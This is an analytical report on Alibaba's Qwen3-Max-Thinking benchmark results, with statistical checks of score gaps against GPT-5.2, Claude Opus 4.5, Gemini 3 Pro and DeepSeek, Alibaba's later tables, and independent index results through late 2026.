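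Qwen3-Max-Thinking's comfortable lead over DeepSeek in reasoning depends on which DeepSeek model is in the table. Qwen3-Max-Thinking would do much worse against Speciale, which scored higher on HLE (30.6 to 30.2), LiveCodeBench (88.7 to 85.9), HMMT Feb 25 (99.2 to 98.0) and IMO-AnswerBench (84.5 to 83.9). Most of the differences between the two are tiny, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking still leads on GPQA, by 1.7 points, and on HMMT Nov 25, by 0.3.

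The companies also tested their models with search tools in different ways. Anthropic tested Claude with tools but without extended reasoning. It then looked for correct answers that Claude might have found on websites containing the exam, reviewed them by hand and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a list of blocked websites for Deep Think. Alibaba has described neither precaution for its January score. Part of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 6.6-point lead over Claude on HLE with tools may therefore come from Anthropic's stricter test.

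### Different harnesses for software repairs

Each developer chooses its own harness for SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek V3.2's score stayed between 72 and 74 when DeepSeek tried several harnesses, so the choice hardly mattered for that model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77% and Gemini 3 Pro at 73%, while their makers reported 80.9% and 76.2%. Both scores are three or four points lower in Epoch's tests, but the gap between the two models is nearly the same. A shared harness can shift every score and still give a fair comparison. The January table seems to combine four developers' harnesses with an undisclosed one for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking trails Gemini by 0.9 points, which is much smaller than the three- or four-point shift in Epoch's tests.

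More reasoning doesn't always help, either. Anthropic's 80.9 comes from a run without extended thinking, and with it Claude scored 80.6.

### How much could chance explain?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. Another sample of equally hard questions would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large that difference would typically be:

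standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Qwen3-Max-Thinking on GPQA, p is 0.874 and n is 198, the size of GPQA Diamond. The standard error is therefore √(0.874 × 0.126 / 198) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the model's true ability, which puts Qwen3-Max-Thinking's true ability between about 83 and 92.

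The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score, because both scores could be off. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, which is 3.4 points for Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5. Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads by 0.4 points, less than one question is worth. Confirming a true lead of that size by this method would take about 56,000 questions.

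GPT-5.2's five-point lead on GPQA is only about 1.7 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in ten.

Running a test several times removes only some of the uncertainty. Anthropic averaged five runs on GPQA, which reduces the effect of randomness in how a model words its reasoning. But all five runs used the same 198 questions, so if those happen to suit Claude, they suit it in every run. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty of such averages but is still a reasonable guide.

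Some independent testers print an error margin beside every result. Vals AI's *Qwen 3 Max Thinking* (2026) reports margins from 0.35 to 4.28 points across its tests. Alibaba gives no margins, so the table below estimates them from the number of questions. The last column shows roughly how large a gap must be to exceed two standard errors, assuming the rival's score is similar.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of Qwen's score | Gap needed |
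|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | 12,342 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | 5,700 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HLE | 2,158 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| HLE with tools | 2,158 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 750 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| IFBench | 300 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| τ²-Bench | 279 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
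| MultiChallenge | 273 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| DeepPlanning | 240 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| GPQA | 198 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| VitaBench (combined tasks) | 100 | 4.9 | 13.9 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| HMMT Feb 25 | 30 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | 30 | 4.1 | 11.6 |

BFCL-V4 is missing because its score is a weighted average of several tests, so no single question count fits the formula. The LiveCodeBench margin would be wider if Alibaba used only part of the problem set, as DeepSeek did with problems from August 2024 to April 2025.

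### A sharper test, question by question

The two models answered the same questions, but the formula is meant for scores from separate sets of questions. Comparing their answers question by question can settle whether a gap is due to chance when the total scores are inconclusive.

On GPQA, Qwen3-Max-Thinking got about 25 questions wrong and GPT-5.2 about 15. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking missed all 15 of the questions that GPT-5.2 missed, the models differed on only ten questions, and GPT-5.2 got all ten right. If the models were equally good, each of those ten would be a coin toss, and one of them would get all ten right only about once in 500 tries, so GPT-5.2 would almost certainly be better.

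If the two models never failed the same question, they would differ on 40 questions, with GPT-5.2 alone correct on 25 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking alone correct on 15. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the result would be weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is better.

The totals are 87.4 and 92.4 in both cases. The actual overlap in errors is probably somewhere between the two, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for another. Measuring it would require the individual answers, and Alibaba published only totals. With those answers, some of the gaps that look uncertain here would probably turn out to be real.

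### Close results and wide ones

On IMO-AnswerBench, Qwen3-Max-Thinking is 0.1 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.6 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The standard error of each gap is 2.6 points, so these differences are too small to rank the three models. GPT-5.2's 2.4-point lead over Qwen3-Max-Thinking is also within one standard error.

The HMMT contests have too few problems to rank models that solve nearly all of them. On HMMT Nov 25, Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads Gemini by 1.4 points, with a standard error of about six points. The standard error formula is only rough when scores are this close to 100%, but a lead of less than half a problem isn't meaningful under any formula.

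Qwen3-Max-Thinking is also level with Gemini on IFBench, where it leads by 0.5 points, and on MultiChallenge, where it trails by 0.9. Both gaps are well within their standard errors of about four points. Its leads over Claude, 12.9 points on IFBench and 9.1 on MultiChallenge, both exceed two standard errors, though the second only just does.

C-Eval has so many questions that chance has little effect on scores. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 0.3-point lead over Gemini is about one standard error, so it could be luck. Its leads of 0.8 points over DeepSeek and 1.5 over Claude are too large to be luck, but prompt wording could explain them, since different prompts moved MMLU-Pro scores by about two points. Only the 3.2-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too large for either explanation.

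On MMLU-Pro, Gemini's lead of 4.1 points is nearly ten standard errors, and Claude's lead of 3.8 is nine. GPT-5.2's lead of 1.7 is about four standard errors, so it isn't luck, but a different prompt could account for it.

On BFCL-V4, Claude's 9.8-point lead over Qwen3-Max-Thinking would exceed two standard errors if the benchmark had about 165 equally weighted questions, and it almost certainly has more because it has so many separate parts. Gemini's 4.8-point lead over Qwen3-Max-Thinking would need about 730 questions to pass the same threshold, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 4.6-point lead over GPT-5.2 would need about 850. Those two leads remain uncertain without a breakdown of the scores.

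Chance can't explain Qwen3-Max-Thinking's leads on Arena-Hard v2 either, since the smallest, over Gemini, is nearly five standard errors. But the judge may have preferred the style of its answers even if they weren't better.

The size of a gap is a poor guide to whether it is real. Claude's 2.8-point lead on MMLU-Redux is more than six standard errors, while its 5.3-point lead on AA-LCR is less than one because AA-LCR has only 100 questions.

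### Which gaps are clear?

The table below sorts all 73 comparisons. A gap is clear if it exceeds two standard errors and is larger than the known effects of different test conditions on that benchmark. A gap is indistinguishable from zero if smaller than one standard error. All other gaps are uncertain.

Several gaps that would otherwise be clear are uncertain because of test conditions. The main cases are small gaps on the knowledge exams, Claude's lead on SWE-bench Verified, and every lead on HLE with tools, where the search software could change scores by several points. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's lead over DeepSeek V3.2 on LiveCodeBench is uncertain because it falls from 5.1 points to 2.6 with DeepSeek's own figure. The classification of the VitaBench gaps as clear or uncertain assumes that Alibaba used the 100 combined tasks.

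A few of the clear gaps may still be luck. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking were exactly as good as the American models at everything, two or three of its 54 comparisons with them would still show gaps of more than two standard errors. The gaps most likely to be luck are those that barely exceed that threshold, such as its lead over Claude on MultiChallenge and Claude's lead over it on VitaBench.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking leads the American models in 22 comparisons and trails them in 32. Among the clear gaps, it leads in six and trails in ten, and three of the six leads are on Arena-Hard v2.

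| Rival | Clear lead for Qwen | Clear deficit for Qwen | Uncertain | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | C-Eval +3.2, Arena-Hard v2 +9.6 | HLE −5.3, DeepPlanning −15.9 | MMLU-Pro −1.7, MMLU-Redux −2.2, GPQA −5.0, LiveCodeBench −1.8, SWE-bench Verified −4.7, HLE with tools +4.3, IFBench −4.5, MultiChallenge +5.4, BFCL-V4 +4.6 | HMMT Feb 25 −1.4, IMO-AnswerBench −2.4, τ²-Bench +1.2, VitaBench +2.7, AA-LCR −4.0 |
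| Claude Opus 4.5 | IFBench +12.9, MultiChallenge +9.1, Arena-Hard v2 +13.5 | MMLU-Pro −3.8, MMLU-Redux −2.8, BFCL-V4 −9.8, VitaBench −15.4 | C-Eval +1.5, SWE-bench Verified −5.6, HLE with tools +6.6, τ²-Bench −3.6, DeepPlanning −5.2 | GPQA +0.4, HLE −0.6, LiveCodeBench +1.1, IMO-AnswerBench −0.1, AA-LCR −5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arena-Hard v2 +8.5 | MMLU-Pro −4.1, MMLU-Redux −3.1, HLE −7.3, LiveCodeBench −4.8 | GPQA −4.5, HLE with tools +4.0, τ²-Bench −3.3, BFCL-V4 −4.8, VitaBench −10.7, DeepPlanning +5.4 | C-Eval +0.3, HMMT Feb 25 +0.5, HMMT Nov 25 +1.4, IMO-AnswerBench +0.6, SWE-bench Verified −0.9, IFBench +0.5, MultiChallenge −0.9, AA-LCR −2.0 |
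| DeepSeek V3.2 | HLE +5.1, IMO-AnswerBench +5.6, IFBench +10.2, MultiChallenge +16.0, Arena-Hard v2 +23.7 | None | MMLU-Pro +0.7, MMLU-Redux −1.7, C-Eval +0.8, GPQA +5.0, LiveCodeBench +5.1, HMMT Feb 25 +5.5, HLE with tools +9.0, BFCL-V4 +6.5, DeepPlanning +7.1 | HMMT Nov 25 +4.5, SWE-bench Verified +2.2, τ²-Bench +1.8, VitaBench −3.2, AA-LCR +3.7 |

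## What did Alibaba's later tables change?

On 16 February 2026, three weeks after Qwen3-Max-Thinking came out, Qwen released its next model, Qwen3.5, with a longer results table. The language part of the table has 40 benchmarks, 18 from the January table and 22 new. It lists Qwen3-Max-Thinking beside the same three American models, but Kimi K2.5 replaces DeepSeek V3.2.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking looks much weaker in the later tables. In the January table, it trailed the best American score by an average of 3.9 points per benchmark. On the 22 added benchmarks, it trails by an average of 11.1 points and never comes first. It also loses all four of its first places from January. GPT-5.2 overtakes it on HMMT Nov 25, Kimi K2.5 overtakes it on C-Eval and HLE with tools, and the later tables omit Arena-Hard v2. Against the American models alone, it leads on two of the 40 rows, C-Eval and HLE with tools.

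### Which scores changed?

Eight of the 72 cells for the four models on the 18 shared benchmarks differ from January. The table below shows these eight and Gemini 3 Pro's τ²-Bench score, which did not change.

| Benchmark | Model | January | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT Feb 25 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 92.9 |
| HMMT Feb 25 | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | GPT-5.2 | – | 100 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 93.3 |
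| HLE with tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5.2 | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| τ²-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.1 | 84.6 |

Alibaba's later tables fill in the empty cells, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 94.7 on HMMT Nov 25 ranks second, 5.3 points behind GPT-5.2's perfect score and 1.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The gap to GPT-5.2 is only about one and a half problems, so it could still be due to chance.

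The τ²-Bench scores rose because Alibaba Cloud applied Anthropic's corrections to the airline cases. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 2.5 points but fell from third to last among the four models. GPT-5.2 gained 6.2 points and Claude Opus 4.5 5.9.

The airline cases make up a third of the average, so if nothing else changed, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's airline score rose by about 7.5 points, compared with about 18 for each of the other two. This may be because agents lost points under the old answer key for finding a permitted way around a rule. An agent that refused the customer's request had lost nothing, so it had less to gain from the corrections.

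Gemini 3 Pro's τ²-Bench score probably doesn't include the corrections. According to a footnote to the February table, they apply to every model, but Gemini 3 Pro's score of 85.4 is the same one Google had published for the uncorrected test. If it gained only as much as Qwen3-Max-Thinking did, it would score 87.9 and lead by 3.3 points instead of 0.8. All three American models lead Qwen3-Max-Thinking on τ²-Bench, but only Claude Opus 4.5's seven-point lead is too large to attribute to chance.

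Arena-Hard v2, on which Qwen3-Max-Thinking had its widest lead, is the only January benchmark that Alibaba dropped. Alibaba gave no reason. It may have wanted to retire a test with an ageing baseline and an unreliable judge, or Qwen3.5 may have scored lower on it than its predecessor. Alibaba hasn't published a Qwen3.5 score that would show which explanation is right.

### The 22 added benchmarks

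The next table lists the new rows, starting with Qwen3-Max-Thinking's largest deficit to the best American model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Jobs at a computer's command line | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 22.5 | −36.8 |
| Tool Decathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 43.8 | 43.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | −25.0 |
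| MCP-Mark | Tasks in online services such as GitHub | 57.5 | 42.3 | 53.9 | 33.5 | −24.0 |
| WideSearch | Collecting many facts from the web | 76.8 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 57.9 | −18.9 |
| PolyMATH | Mathematics in many languages | 62.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 64.7 | −16.9 |
| BrowseComp-zh | Obscure facts on the Chinese web | 76.1 | 62.4 | 66.8 | 60.9 | −15.2 |
| BrowseComp | Obscure facts on the web | 65.8 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 53.9 | −13.9 |
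| SecCodeBench | Writing secure code | 68.7 | 68.6 | 62.4 | 57.5 | −11.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Software repairs beyond Python | 72.0 | 77.5 | 65.0 | 66.7 | −10.8 |
| HLE-Verified | HLE with its errors corrected | 43.3 | 38.8 | 48.0 | 37.6 | −10.4 |
| MMLU-ProX | MMLU-Pro in 29 languages | 83.7 | 85.7 | 87.7 | 78.5 | −9.2 |
| INCLUDE | Regional exam questions in local languages | 87.5 | 86.2 | 90.5 | 82.3 | −8.2 |
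| LongBench v2 | Questions about long documents | 54.5 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 60.6 | −7.6 |
| Global PIQA | Physical common sense in many languages | 90.9 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 86.0 | −7.2 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions from many fields | 67.9 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 67.3 | −6.7 |
| MMMLU | MMLU in translation | 89.5 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 84.4 | −6.2 |
| MAXIFE | Instructions in many languages | 88.4 | 79.2 | 87.5 | 84.0 | −4.4 |
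| AIME26 | Mathematics contest, 2026 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 93.3 | −3.4 |
| WMT24++ | Translation, 55 languages | 78.8 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 77.6 | −3.1 |
| NOVA-63 | Exam questions in many languages | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 54.2 | −2.5 |
| IFEval | Simple, checkable instructions | 94.8 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | −1.4 |
| Seal-0 | Questions with conflicting search results | 45.0 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 46.9 | −0.8 |

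Qwen3-Max-Thinking is last of these four models on 15 of the 22 rows. It is last on six of the 18 shared rows. Its best results among the new rows are second place on Seal-0 and a tie with Claude Opus 4.5 for second on AIME26.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking falls furthest behind in work that takes many steps. It trails the best American model by an average of 17.4 points on the nine added rows that Alibaba lists under general, search or coding agents, and by 6.7 points on the other 13.

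Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores 22.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, while every other model in the row scores above 50, including Kimi K2.5 (50.8) and Qwen3.5 (52.5). Its gap to Claude Opus 4.5 would be too large to be due to chance even if the test had only 30 tasks. The model does reasonably well on SWE-bench Verified, so it can write code and work with files. It may struggle with longer or less familiar tasks, or it may not have suited the harness. A harness problem seems less likely to also explain its poor results on Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark, since those tests involve quite different software.

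This omission mattered to customers because Alibaba Cloud's January launch post included instructions for running the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. The post had no benchmark for command-line work.

The added rows are evidence against VentureBeat's view that the model was "uniquely suited" to complex, multi-step agentic work. VentureBeat based that view on the model's January lead on HLE with tools, which tests the narrow skill of searching for the answer to one hard exam question. Despite its strength on Chinese exams, the model is last of the four even on BrowseComp-zh.

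The January table also had no tests in languages other than English and Chinese. Eight of the added rows are multilingual, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking is last on six of them. MMLU-ProX allows the most direct comparison because it translates MMLU-Pro's questions into 29 languages. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores 7.2 points lower on it than on MMLU-Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 drops by 3.8 points, GPT-5.2 by 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro by 2.1.

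Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both score 7.6 points higher on HLE-Verified than in the text-only rerun of the original exam, so the gap between them is still 10.4 points. These results don't suggest that wrong answer keys explain Qwen3-Max-Thinking's weak HLE result.

### How much does the choice of benchmarks matter?

The next table gives Qwen3-Max-Thinking's average gap to each American model, in points. It separates the effect of the new scores from that of the new benchmarks.

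| Rival | January table | The 18 shared rows, February scores | The 22 added rows | Ahead and behind, all 40 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −7.7 | 8 and 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −7.7 | 10 and 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.3 | −1.7 | −7.8 | 10 and 30 |

The corrections, the filled cells and the removal of Arena-Hard v2 set Qwen3-Max-Thinking back by a point or less against each rival. Nearly all of the decline comes from the added benchmarks, and a few very large deficits explain only part of it. Outliers hardly affect the median gap to the best American model, and that gap is still 8.7 points on the added rows, compared with 4.1 in the January table.

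The two tables cover 41 different benchmarks, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's average gap to the best American model depends heavily on which 19 are chosen. On the latest scores, it trails by 2.1 points on the 19 most favorable benchmarks and by 14.2 on the 19 least favorable. On the 19 that Alibaba used in January, it trails by 4.5. Fewer than one in a hundred random selections of 19 from the 41 would show a gap that small.

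That calculation shows that the claim "comparable" depended heavily on which tests were in the table. It doesn't prove that Alibaba picked the January rows to flatter its model, because the 41 benchmarks aren't a neutral pool. Alibaba chose all of them, and it chose the added ones for the launch of a different model.

The kind of benchmark can change a comparison a great deal, even without any intent to flatter. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates that models with downloadable weights take roughly four to six months to catch up with the best closed models on public benchmarks, and eight to ten months on benchmarks whose questions are private. The lag may look shorter on public benchmarks because developers can train for them, deliberately or not. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a closed model, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but nearly all of the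 benchmarks in Alibaba's tables are public.

### Was the January selection unfair?

There are innocent explanations for much of the difference. A launch post has limited space, and no developer reports every test. The 2026 AIME took place in February, so Alibaba could not have included it in the January table. That table also includes the model's poor results on VitaBench and DeepPlanning, which a company trying to hide weaknesses would have left out.

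The February table has its own bias because Alibaba made it to promote Qwen3.5, which looks like a bigger advance if the older model trails badly. Qwen3.5 beats Qwen3-Max-Thinking by an average of 1.3 points on the 18 shared benchmarks and 7.1 points on the 22 added ones. Alibaba also had little reason to find the best settings for a model it was about to replace.

In the table Alibaba published at each model's launch, the model trailed the best American score by about four points on average (3.9 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking in January and 4.0 for Qwen3.5 in February). Qwen3.5's deficit is about the same on the shared rows and the added ones, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking's differs between the two sets.

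The bias towards Qwen3.5 can explain why Alibaba chose these 22 rows, but not the scores in them. All three American models also beat Qwen3-Max-Thinking on Terminal-Bench 2, Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark, by 8.8 to 36.8 points. The January table seems to have given a reasonable picture of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's exam knowledge, mathematics and contest programming, but a misleading one of its value as an agent or in languages other than English and Chinese.

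### From Qwen3.5 to Qwen4-Max

Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters, less than half as many as Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and uses 17 billion of them for each token. Anyone can download it. Alibaba Cloud reports that it produces text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max with a context of 32,000 tokens, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. It also costs much less, at $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens.

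The smaller model scores higher than Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 28 of the 40 rows, ties on three and scores lower on nine. Those nine include LiveCodeBench and all four mathematics contests in English, so customers had some reason to keep using the older model for contest problems. Alibaba attributes Qwen3.5's improvement mainly to reinforcement learning on a much wider range of simulated tasks, which fits the large gains on agent benchmarks.

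Press coverage again slightly overstated Qwen's results. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight model race is far from* credited Qwen3.5 with top scores in instruction following and multilingualism. Qwen3.5 does lead on two instruction-following benchmarks, IFBench and MultiChallenge, but it leads on only one of the eight multilingual benchmarks, NOVA-63, while Gemini 3 Pro leads on six.

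The easiest way to track Alibaba's later flagships is the composite index from Artificial Analysis, though Artificial Analysis has revised it several times. Raschka (2026) points out that scores from two versions of the index may differ because of the tests as well as the models. Each row below therefore compares a Qwen model with another model from about the same time.

| Qwen model | When | Index score | Another model's score |
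|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | January 2026 | 40 | 47 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 56.6 | 57.2 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 56 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Qwen3.8-Max, September version | Late 2026 | 34 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Qwen3.7-Max was just behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It had the lowest rate of false answers among the leading models on a factual test, partly because it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

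On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agent tasks more weight in the index and replaced several tests with harder ones. Qwen3.7-Max's score then dropped by about ten points, to 46, although the model hadn't changed. Qwen3.8-Max regained those points in August, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. It did so partly by working longer, taking 64 steps per task on one test of office work, compared with 14 for its predecessor. It was still five points behind Claude Opus 5, the leader in Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026).

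The next revision of the index was harder still. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September version of the model a score of 34, ten points below the median of comparable models. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores 36. No score is available for Qwen3-Max-Thinking on this revision, but it would very likely be below 34, since two later flagships each improved substantially on their predecessor.

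Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported the company's claim that it beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Qwen4-Max came first in only four of the full table's 16 rows. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 leads each of the other 12.

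## Did independent testers find the same?

Independent testers got scores close to Alibaba's on several individual benchmarks, but their overall ranking was less favorable. On the composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Qwen3-Max-Thinking is 8 to 11 points behind the three American models. It is also two points behind DeepSeek V3.2, which it beats on 17 of the 19 benchmarks in the January table. Vals AI, another testing firm, found it strong in finance but worse at software work than the older Qwen3-Max.

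### How the index works

Artificial Analysis published its results on 29 January 2026, three days after Alibaba released the model. Its Intelligence Index combines ten tests into one number. Version 4.0, then in use, had four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model does | In the January table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produces documents, slides and spreadsheets | No |
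| Agents | τ²-Bench, phone cases only | Helps a customer fix a phone problem | As a third of an average |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Completes jobs at a command line | No |
| Coding | SciCode | Writes programs for scientific problems | No |
| Scientific reasoning | HLE | Answers expert questions without tools | Yes |
| Scientific reasoning | GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | Yes |
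| Scientific reasoning | CritPt | Solves unpublished research-level physics problems | No |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts, or admits that it can't | No |
| General | AA-LCR | Reasons over long documents | Yes |
| General | IFBench | Obeys precise instructions | Yes |

The firm runs every model itself, with the same prompts and no worked examples. It lets a reasoning model write as much as the developer allows and repeats a failed request up to 30 times, so a broken connection doesn't count as a wrong answer. The score is the share of single attempts that succeed, averaged over several runs on some tests. The results are therefore for standard mode, and neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI reported heavy-mode results.

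Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, released that month, dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, on which the best models were close to the maximum score. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a…*, the change lowered the highest score on the index from 73 to 50. Two of the three dropped tests are in the January table.

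### Where the model ranks

The table below combines scores from Artificial Analysis's January report with the American models' scores on the same version of the index, from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. A dash means neither source gives a score.

| Model | Index | Office work, GDPval-AA (Elo) | Factual recall, AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 1428 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 1399 | 10 |
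| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | – | 13 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 1316 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | 1186 | −23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 1192 | – |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | 1170 | −34 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40 | 1074 | −30 |
| Preview version | 32 | 958 | – |

The other Chinese models in the table all have public weights, so on this index Alibaba's closed flagship scored the same as or lower than models that anyone could download.

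Qwen3-Max-Thinking trails the American models by much more on this index than in the January table, where its average deficits were between 0.4 and 1.3 points. The gap is closer to the one on the 22 benchmarks that Alibaba added in February, where the model trails each of the three by nearly eight points. Alibaba chose those benchmarks to promote a newer model, but the firm behind the index had no such motive and found a similar gap using mostly different tests.

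Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Qwen3 Max Thinking* now marks the model as outdated. The model's score of 21 on a later, harder version of the index is estimated rather than measured.

### Wrong answers and admitted ignorance

AA-Omniscience tests models with factual questions from many technical fields. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

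Gemini 3 Pro's score of 13 is roughly the percentage of questions it answered correctly minus the percentage it answered incorrectly. It answered 54% correctly. On the remaining 46%, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time and declined the rest, so it got about 40% of all the questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 43% correctly but scored just three points lower, because it declined a larger share of the remaining questions.

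Qwen3-Max-Thinking's score of −34 means that it gave 34 more wrong answers than correct ones per 100 questions. It got at most 33% right, since 33% right and 67% wrong gives −34, and it got fewer right if it declined some questions. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 got at most about 38% right.

This fits the model's results on HLE, where it expressed confidence in nearly all of its answers and got most of them wrong. It also helps explain why the model can lose to DeepSeek V3.2 here despite beating it on most of Alibaba's knowledge tests. Unlike multiple-choice exams, AA-Omniscience penalises guessing, and it gives the model no search tool. Alibaba says search reduces the model's false statements, which may well be true, but that doesn't help with an ordinary API request made without search.

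### Office work

GDPval-AA is the closest of the ten tests to ordinary paid work. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries that require the kinds of files professionals produce. Every model uses the same harness, which lets it browse the web and run commands. A judge, initially Gemini 3 Pro, then compares two models' files for the same task without knowing which model made which.

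Artificial Analysis turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual scale, a 400-point advantage means ten wins for every loss. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is rated 1170, 16 points below DeepSeek V3.2, so it would win about 48% of their comparisons. It would win about 30% against Kimi K2.5, 21% against Claude Opus 4.5, 18% against GPT-5.2 and 77% against its own Preview version.

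Alibaba's Arena-Hard v2 scores imply far better odds, 69% against GPT-5.2 and 74% against Claude Opus 4.5. That benchmark gave the model its widest lead in the January table, but the lead doesn't hold for office work. The two tests use different judges and tasks, which may explain the gap. A judge of office work has to look at a finished spreadsheet or presentation, so a fluent, neatly arranged reply probably counts for less.

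The January rating of 1170 can't be compared with GDPval-AA ratings published since June 2026, when Artificial Analysis reset the scale so that human experts' work scored 1000. So the 1170 doesn't mean that the model does better work than a human expert.

### The same benchmarks, tested again

On IFBench, Artificial Analysis measured 71% and Alibaba reported 70.9%. Artificial Analysis runs each of 294 questions five times and uses the benchmark's loose scoring. Because the results are so close, Alibaba probably used loose scoring too.

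The HLE results differ more. Artificial Analysis measured 26%, compared with 30.2% in the January table. Both scores cover only the text questions, so the difference is about 90 questions out of 2,158, too many to be due to chance. But the firm's HLE scores are also lower for other models. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* reports the firm's score for GPT-5.2.

| Model | HLE, January table | HLE, Artificial Analysis | Difference |
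|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 | 31.4 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.2 | 26 | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25.1 | 22 | −3.1 |

All three models score three or four points lower on HLE in Artificial Analysis's tests than in the January table, and the gaps between them hardly change. GPT-5.2 may have run at a lower reasoning setting than in January, which would account for some of its drop. Another likely cause is the grader, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Artificial Analysis used to decide whether answers matched the reference. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its graders in August, scores rose slightly. These results show no sign that Alibaba inflated its own model's HLE score relative to the others.

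The firm also ran GPQA Diamond, AA-LCR and the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench as parts of the index, but its January report doesn't give those scores separately. Some websites appear to list the wrong model's scores for them. Design for Online's *Qwen* gives Qwen3-Max-Thinking 77.6 on GPQA, 57.7 on AA-LCR and 83.6 on τ²-Bench. But it also gives the model 12 on HLE, 53.8 on IFBench and 32.5 on the index, which are the Preview version's scores. The first three are almost certainly the Preview version's too.

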